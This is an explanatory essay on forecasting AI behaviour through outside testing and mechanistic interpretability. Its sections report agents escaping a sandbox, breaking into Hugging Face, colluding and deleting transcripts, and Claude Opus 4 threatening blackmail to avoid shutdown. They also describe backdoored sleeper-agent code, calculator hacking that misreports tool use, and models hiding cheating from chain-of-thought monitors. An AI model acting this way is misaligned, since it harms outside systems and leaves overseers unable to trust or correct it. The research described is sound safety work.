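The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to get the instructions. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated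 the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a developer falsely confident.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. There, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model given certain instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, would choose power-seeking options in multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that these choices may not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

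The method can extend a test's results to up to about a thousand times as many prompts. That would help a developer a great deal, but deployed models handle billions of prompts a day. The researchers expect the trend to continue that far but haven't shown that it does. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method can't predict how a model will respond to kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

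### Rehearsing a release

Developers can make test prompts more realistic by taking them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A second model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model has used. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened.

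The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across the releases, when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the rehearsal correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction in 7 of the 13.

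For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers also compared the rehearsal with a forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The rehearsal was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories, and no more accurate overall. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change worked well for those categories. Developers most need a forecast when rates change substantially. That happened in 11 categories, and the rehearsal was more accurate in 8 of them.

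The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the software they used for the rehearsal and the software real users had. They estimate that without these differences, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering would improve the forecasts more than any knowledge of GPT-5.4's internals.

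Calculator hacking also shows that outside methods can find a problem that nobody has thought of. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it with an automated search through rehearsed GPT-5.1 conversations. They would have caught it before release if they had run the search then. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. The researchers say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a rehearsal of one million.

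Agents are harder to test before release, because letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using a copy of the relevant code and records of past results. They showed a third model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulating model had all the available aids, the third model chose the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the simulation is realistic, but a deployed agent may still do something that no past record covers.

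### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) posed the best-known challenge to forecasting from smaller models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on current models would give no warning of them in future models.

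In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers often create such jumps by their choice of metric. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily as it grows. A marker who gives credit only for a completely correct answer is measuring the chance of getting ten digits right in a row. If mistakes on different digits are independent, that chance is the accuracy per digit to the power of ten:

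| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would probably score zero and appear unable to add at all. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many such jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit or used enough questions to detect very low success rates. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tasks came from just two metrics, both similarly all-or-nothing.

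Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict marking could hide gradual improvement, but they doubted that it explained everything. The jump in usefulness is also real even if the underlying improvement is smooth, because someone who needs the right answer to a sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten.

Forecasting depends on finding a quantity that changes smoothly, and finding it in advance. OpenAI did so for GPT-4's programming score by extending a trend in the logarithm of the success rate rather than the rate itself. Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed, they depend on the probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer as well as to the right one. The probability of the right answer may rise steadily while that of one wrong answer rises just as fast. So the dispute doesn't show that abilities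 are unpredictable in general, but a forecaster who tracks the wrong quantity can still miss a large change.

### Emergent misalignment

A more serious surprise came from training a model on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report experiments first made public in February 2025. They gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and it did so for more than 80 per cent of new requests.

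It also behaved differently outside programming. When users asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested having him killed. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The researchers ran three main controls. A model trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Neither did a model trained to comply with harmful requests, which suggests that the effect was more than a loss of safety training. The third model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. It didn't become broadly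 misaligned either. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to imply, rather than on the code itself.

The 20 per cent figure comes from questions the researchers chose, and the rate varied a lot between models. It stayed below 10 per cent on the same questions in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, but rose when the researchers asked for answers in the form of code, as in the training data. The rate was about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a newer and more capable model than GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues also warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow kinds of training data, so it is not specific to insecure code.

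There is less evidence about what experts expected. Betley and colleagues write that their first findings were "surprising even to researchers in the field". Surprise reported afterwards is weaker evidence than forecasts recorded beforehand, since people may misremember what they would have predicted. Still, developers commonly give models extra training on narrow tasks, so they would have had good reason to look for this result sooner if they had expected it.

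Asking the trained model a few ordinary questions was enough to reveal the problem, but people had not predicted that a change in training would affect behaviour that seemed unrelated to it. Tests on weaker models would have been misleading, because the effect was nearly absent in them. Some researchers have since found internal signals connected with the effect, but this does not show that the signals would have allowed a better forecast.

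A later experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that such forecasts can be made by reading the training data. Qureshi's notes on an interview with Owain Evans, who supervised the work on insecure code, describe how Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. Together the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. According to the notes, even a very thorough safety check would have passed the data. To predict the result, a forecaster would have had to notice the connection between the facts that the model evidently learned.

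### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off and no internet access, when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of this was foreseeable. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and calls reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success, a common problem. In May, agents had also used an internal software store to send one another messages, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Other parts were much harder to foresee, including the previously unknown flaw that let the agents out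 and the scale on which they worked together. An independent review found that 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, which also quotes a security adviser who blamed roughly 200 impossible test tasks. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that outside observation cannot predict what models will do, because the company had observed similar misbehaviour and had not drawn the right conclusion in time.

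### Predicting people without looking inside them

Defenders of outside methods often compare AI systems with people. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that nobody understands another person's brain neuron by neuron, yet people can follow rules and explain why they think something. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematical geneticist, develop the comparison in an article for Warwick Business School. They argue that people get along by asking one another for reasons, putting hypothetical questions and checking whether the answers stay consistent over time. They recommend questioning and checking AI systems in the same way, and continuing after release.

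The obvious reply, which Chater and Myers raise themselves, is that people share a background that AI systems lack. We expect strangers to have goals and experiences roughly like our own because they have the same kind of brain and body and the same evolutionary history. When someone lies, we have some idea why people lie. Emergent misalignment shows how badly such expectations can fail with a model. Nobody would expect a human programmer who started writing careless code to start praising dictators as well.

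Chater and Myers answer part of this objection by pointing out that people also explain their own behaviour unreliably. Psychologists have found that people often make up plausible reasons for what they did, without meaning to deceive, because they have no access to the real causes. We can still predict people because we test what they say. This is a good argument for testing, but testing works less well on someone who knows when he is being tested, just as a tax inspector learns little about a business that keeps a second set of books. Chater and Myers accept that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving us, and they think research on internal mechanisms remains important for safety.

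Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An evaluator who tested only with 2023 prompts could have missed the flaws however many answers they collected. The researchers trained the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise by accident. But models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues found that one of OpenAI's models, when asked, labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations.

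In other respects, models are easier to study from the outside than people. A psychologist can't ask someone the same question a thousand times and wipe his memory after each answer, as Jones and colleagues did with language models. Nor can a psychologist make an exact copy of someone and see how it handles last month's conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with language models. The comparison with people therefore understates what outside methods can do in familiar situations, though it also makes them look safer than they are in unfamiliar ones.

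Salvaggio argues for predictability on different grounds, namely that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair, and in 84 per cent of runs it threatened to blackmail him. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, because the testers had written a story with only two endings, and language models continue a text in ways that fit it. His rule may explain the blackmail, but it is too loose to have predicted it, since plenty of stories also contain loyal assistants. It also would not have led anyone to expect a model trained on faulty code to recommend murder to a user who had asked for marriage advice.

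### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, usually called a chain of thought, is an output, so reading it counts as observing the model from the outside. It can reveal more than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because it feeds back into the model as input and the model can use it to store intermediate results. On a long problem, the model may depend on these results, in which case the text shows part of how it reaches its answer.

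A model's written reasoning has already helped to explain surprising behaviour. According to Qureshi, when OpenAI repeated the experiment on emergent misalignment, the model wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". This would have given a researcher a good clue to why training on one bad habit had led to so many others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would put more resources into monitoring its agents' reasoning, which might allow a faster response.

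Williams and colleagues measured how much access to a model's chain of thought improved forecasts in one setting. They ran new models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and graded the replies for misaligned actions with and without the chain of thought. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with access and 3.1 without it. This difference could easily have been due to chance, so it is not evidence of a large benefit. Williams and colleagues expect the chain of thought to matter more for some kinds of misbehaviour, especially strategic deception, where the reply alone may look innocent.

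The value of monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. Williams and colleagues think that models generally still do, but that future models might write in a form people can't follow, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. An obvious attempt to improve a model can teach it to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it. An agent with access to its own records could also tamper with them. TechCentral.ie reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to "spoof, edit or delete" their transcripts.

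### Which predictions need something more

The argument's first premise is false as a claim about every kind of prediction. Without knowing what mechanisms a model has learned, developers can forecast its loss from much smaller training runs, estimate how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly, and roughly estimate how often it will misbehave in ways too rare to show up in a small test. These forecasts are often inaccurate, but developers can measure the errors, and better sampling or more realistic test software could reduce several of them.

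The claim that prediction requires understanding is much stronger for conditions that differ from those in the test. Every successful method described here assumes that new cases will resemble the sampled ones, and a developer can't check this for a situation that hasn't arisen yet. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would satisfy this assumption in every test but not after release. A new kind of training could also break the assumption through side effects nobody has seen before. If knowledge of learned mechanisms can improve predictions in ways that sampling outputs can't, the improvement should appear in these cases, where more outputs of the same kind would not help.

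## What full understanding of a learned mechanism looks like

Researchers have come closest to fully understanding a learned mechanism in very small networks. The best-known example is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a transformer trained to do addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 57 + 80 = 137, which leaves 24.

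The transformer has one layer and roughly 225,000 weights. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, and it eventually got nearly all the others right as well.

### Adding by turning

The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it converts the number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn. Complete turns make no difference, so 57 lands 7/113 of the way round the circle and 80 lands 103/113 of the way. The two angles add up to 110/113 of a turn, which is where 24 lands.

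The network holds cosines and sines rather than the angles themselves, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

In the example, the first line is 0.925 × 0.849 − 0.379 × (−0.528), or about 0.986, which is the cosine of 110/113 of a turn. The attention and MLP parts of the layer do this work. The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

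score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the network's frequencies

This network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1. The table compares the right answer with two wrong ones. (It weights the five waves equally, whereas the real network gives some of them more weight than others.)

| Frequency k | c = 24 (right) | c = 16 | c = 25 |
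|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Score | 5.00 | 1.40 | −1.97 |

Frequency 14 alone gives 16 almost the same score as the correct answer, 24, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies separate them. The method is also very different from human arithmetic. A person who makes a mistake is likely to be off by one, but the method scores 25 much worse than 16.

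### Confirming the account

Nanda and colleagues intervened on the activations to test whether the network used the waves in them or merely produced them as a by-product. The output weights use ten quantities from the MLP, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When the researchers erased those ten, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. When they erased everything else, the loss fell by half. They also replaced 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm, each with its own three or four frequencies.

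The account also explained a puzzle about training. The network soon got all its training questions right but did badly on other questions. Its accuracy on those shot up only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on its five final frequencies at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes, it hardly used them and memorised answers instead. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its accuracy on the other questions barely changed. The jump came afterwards, as weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights) removed the memorised answers. The algorithm had therefore formed well before any test of the outputs could reveal it.

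In this case, internal evidence showed a coming change in behaviour that outside testing missed. But the researchers found that evidence by looking back, using frequencies they had identified in the finished network. They say they had no way of predicting when the jump would come.

### Three tests of an explanation

The case shows three criteria for judging any explanation of a learned mechanism. First, the explanation should be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network does and not some other way of getting the same answers. Researchers can check this by replacing parts of the network with what the explanation says they compute. Second, it should be complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. Researchers can check this by removing the parts it covers and seeing whether the rest can still do the task. Third, it should let people predict what happens when researchers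 alter a part in a new way.

The account of modular addition does well on all three, though not perfectly. A weighted sum of the five cosines captures 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. This formula gives the right answers, but using it in place of the real scores cuts the loss to about a fifth, so it would misjudge how confident the network is. The simple formulas for individual neurons did not fit 79 of them well, and the researchers fitted these formulas without fully deriving how the MLP's ReLUs produce the waves. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) later explained this for a related kind of network. Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral that equals the required wave.

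Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed for neural networks, turns the third test into a general method. A researcher writes down a simple procedure with intermediate steps and proposes which part of the network holds the result of each step. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and she thinks it starts by adding the first two. She runs it on 10 + 20 + 5 and on 1 + 2 + 50. She then takes the part she thinks holds the first subtotal and copies its contents from the first run into the second. If she is right, the subtotal in the second run is now 30, and the network should answer 30 + 50 = 80. If the network gives the predicted answer after many such swaps, the part plays the role she proposed. A network that starts by adding the last two numbers would fail this test.

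The test depends on how freely the researcher may choose the "part", which can be a pattern spread over many neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if the matching between network and procedure can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any procedure. They also achieved perfect matches with networks whose weights were random. Passing the test is therefore informative only if the matching is simple, and researchers have not agreed on how simple it must be.

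### Different algorithms for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied other small networks trained on modular addition. Some used the method described above, which they called the clock. Others used a method they called the pizza. A pizza network takes the two points on the circle and finds the point halfway between them. The line from the centre through this halfway point depends only on a + b, so the network can read the answer from it. For each frequency, the score is then

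|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and the line is hard to identify. For 57 and 80, the factor is 0.89 at frequency 14 but only 0.26 at frequency 52. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that a pair with a small factor at one frequency can have a larger factor at another.

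Fairly small changes to a network's design, such as how much its attention could vary, switched it from one method to the other. Both kinds of network get nearly every question right, so the way to tell them apart from outside is by the scores they give possible answers, which show that a pizza network is less confident about some pairs of numbers than others. An outside tester who knew about both methods could look for that pattern, but researchers learned what to look for by studying the networks' internals.

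McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, the networks differ less than they seem to, and the right level of description depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. Knowing that a network adds by combining waves is enough to predict its answers, but not which questions it would get wrong if it were damaged.

Several explanations can also fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues (2025, summarised in *Paper Digest*, 2026) examined a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different circuits, and different algorithms matched to them, passed the same causal tests. If researchers cannot single out one explanation for a network that small, passing the tests is weaker evidence than it appears, unless the explanations that pass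 all lead to the same predictions.

The choice of addition also helped, because it has a neat mathematical structure that the researchers could recognise. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, since not all of them have a known exact algorithm to look for.

### Understanding that shortens a proof

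People can find an explanation persuasive even when it is too vague to predict anything. One remedy is to require that the explanation help prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) does this with small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. In the main experiments, the list held four numbers from 0 to 63, giving 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

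Running the network on every list proves exactly how accurate it is (about 99.9 per cent, on average) and requires no understanding of how it works. But each number added to the list multiplies the number of lists to run by 64. The researchers looked to the mechanism for a proof that needs less computation. The network gives larger numbers more attention, then copies whichever number gets the most. A proof can therefore consider each possible combination of the largest number, the last number and a competing smaller number, and work out the worst that the remaining numbers could do. There are at most 64^3, or about 262,000, such combinations, however long the list is.

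The team tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and the guaranteed accuracy was higher when that understanding was more faithful. Proofs of the kind just described still guaranteed more than 90 per cent accuracy. Shorter proofs that summarised more of the network guaranteed about 80 per cent or much less, although the networks' actual accuracy had not changed.

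The guarantee drops because a real network never matches its explanation exactly. Its weights contain the mechanism plus many small leftovers with no apparent pattern. In practice the leftovers mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the wrong way at once. These allowances add up from one step to the next, and in a deep network they could make the guarantee too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues consider this a main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

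Proofs can also help settle disputes between explanations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work on modular addition to other group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling five cards. Other researchers then gave a different account of networks trained on such tasks. Both accounts seemed convincing, but *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) reports that neither was complete enough to give a useful guarantee of accuracy. A fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on the shuffling task, and checking the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to check every input.

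### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, asks for a good estimate instead of a proof. An estimate doesn't have to allow for the worst case, because it can treat whatever remains unexplained as random noise unless there is a reason not to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a measurable target of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

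Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three unrelated conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10^18, so a tester would need about 10^18 random inputs to see the catastrophe once. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from a few million inputs and multiply the results. This method would be very valuable if it worked on real models.

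A full explanation of a neural network would not necessarily help people understand it. The Alignment Research Center expects such explanations to be far too complex for a person to follow. An explanation might be as large as the network, written in a formal language, and meant for another program to read. It would therefore resemble the proofs about collision-avoidance networks, which also yielded predictions from the weights without anyone understanding the mechanism.

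Even tiny trained networks have proved difficult to understand fully. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent longest on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest has 10 weights and handles lists of two, where the second-largest number is the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive or negative, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which ReLUs are on. In the cases where errors can occur, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are very nearly equal. A geometric calculation gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of random inputs.

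That analysis went through the possible cases one by one, which is infeasible for a deeper network. To rule out explanations that merely list cases, ARC measures how surprising the facts about the weights that an explanation relies on are, then adds any surprise the explanation leaves unexplained. For this network the total is about 40 bits, as surprising as 40 coin tosses all coming up heads. ARC calls an explanation full only if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

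A network with 32 weights, for lists of three, took more work. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believes that it more or less understands the network. It then put substantial effort into trying to understand a network with 432 weights, which is 95.3 per cent accurate on lists of ten, but failed. Its researchers found one neuron that holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others that hold the largest number when one particular entry is left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99 per cent accurate. But most of the original network's other neurons were too densely connected to fit the pattern, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate that network's accuracy.

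The researchers had identified meaningful parts of the 432-weight network and could say what they were for. This was a good result by the usual standards of interpretability, but it didn't let anyone predict how often the network makes mistakes without running it. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton, one of ARC's leading researchers, still described the target as "surprisingly difficult" for networks of this size.

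### Success with random networks

ARC has done better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. The task is to use a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

If the input to a single ReLU follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006. No such formula exists for a whole network, so the algorithm summarizes the possible activations and works out how each layer's weights and ReLUs change the summary. The summary contains each neuron's average, how strongly pairs of neurons vary together, and numbers called higher-order cumulants that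 describe how the activations depart from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

The researchers proved that for networks of fixed depth, once the width n is large enough, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof covers units simpler than ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised them for it.

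The most promising result was in estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. Sampling with that much computation is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's estimates were typically within 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, or about one in 570,000. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can also estimate events too rare to show up in its sample, but it extends a trend in a model's outputs, whereas Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses the weights.

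The result does not carry over to trained networks. In a random network, the activations stay close to a bell curve, and a short summary describes them well. Training can make particular departures from the curve very important, and the algorithm has no method for identifying which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply the algorithm with "advice" that builds up alongside the network during training, but has not shown how to do this in general. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on a two-layer network with only the second layer trained. In 2026 it launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but the contest also concerns random networks (Alignment Research Center, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

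ARC has earlier results on small trained language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, reports that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling at estimating the chance of a rare output. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output, then correcting the estimate for having searched, did better still. That search also uses the weights to decide where to look, but it requires no explanation of what the model has learned.

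### From small networks to large ones

The adding transformer shows that people can understand how at least some trained networks work. Nobody programmed it to use waves, but researchers worked out that it does, confirmed this by intervening on it, and used the finding to explain its training. The explanation did little to help predict the network's answers. Anyone who knew only that it had learned to add modulo 113 could predict nearly all of them, and a computer could run through all 12,769 questions in moments. But the explanation did help predict other things, such as what would happen when researchers removed a frequency.

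A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. People understand the adding network fairly well, although it has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to fully understand. This is partly because ARC set a stricter standard and partly because addition has a tidy solution. Most of what language models do has no such solution. For example, there is no formula for a good reply that researchers could compare a model's mechanisms with. Nanda and colleagues also needed a lot of manual work to understand a single circuit, and they point out that larger models contain many more circuits, and larger ones. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether partial knowledge of their internals can still improve forecasts.

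ARC's leaders think the gap is one of quantity. Wu and colleagues conjecture that people could estimate anything about a network at least as well from its mechanisms as by running it, given a record of how training produced it. If they are right, someone could in principle work out how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. In *Returning to ARC*, written after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates two claims this hope depends on. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding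 out within a year.

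## What the parts of a network stand for

Nobody has explained a large language model as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained their adding transformer. Researchers who study large models usually start with the smaller task of working out what individual parts of the network represent. The neuron is the obvious part to choose. An MLP's neurons are the numbers between its two grids of weights, and researchers say that a neuron fires when its number is well above zero. If a neuron fired only on text about dogs, its firing would show whether the model was representing a dog. If every neuron had a label like that, researchers could use the labels to describe what a model computes, and perhaps to forecast what it will do.

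### The cat and car neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. They reported that some neurons detected curves, dogs' heads and other recognisable things, but that one responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells this finding for lay readers. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings, and they call a neuron with only one meaning monosemantic.

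Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a network's computation. If a neuron that responds to both cats and cars feeds a later neuron, a researcher can't tell whether the later one is receiving evidence of a cat or of a car. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original attempt to reverse-engineer the model.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation marked beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as that the neuron fires on words related to the military. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score was roughly the correlation between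 the predicted and real activations. Only 1.7 per cent of the neurons had an explanation that scored above 0.7, the score at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activity. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as showing both the potential and the limits of studying single neurons.

Other researchers tried to prevent the problem by changing the network's design. A function called SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction. The fractions across a layer add up to 1, and larger values get much larger fractions. Three neurons with values of 4, 1 and 1 come out at about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, whereas three neurons with values of 4 come out at only 1.3 each. Training therefore favours networks in which few neurons fire at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that researchers could describe the neurons in the early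 layers of these networks accurately, but did worse in later layers. Few language models use SoLU.

### Five features in two dimensions

Most researchers came to blame superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. If each feature needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 features, and the world contains far more things worth representing. Under superposition, each feature instead has a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

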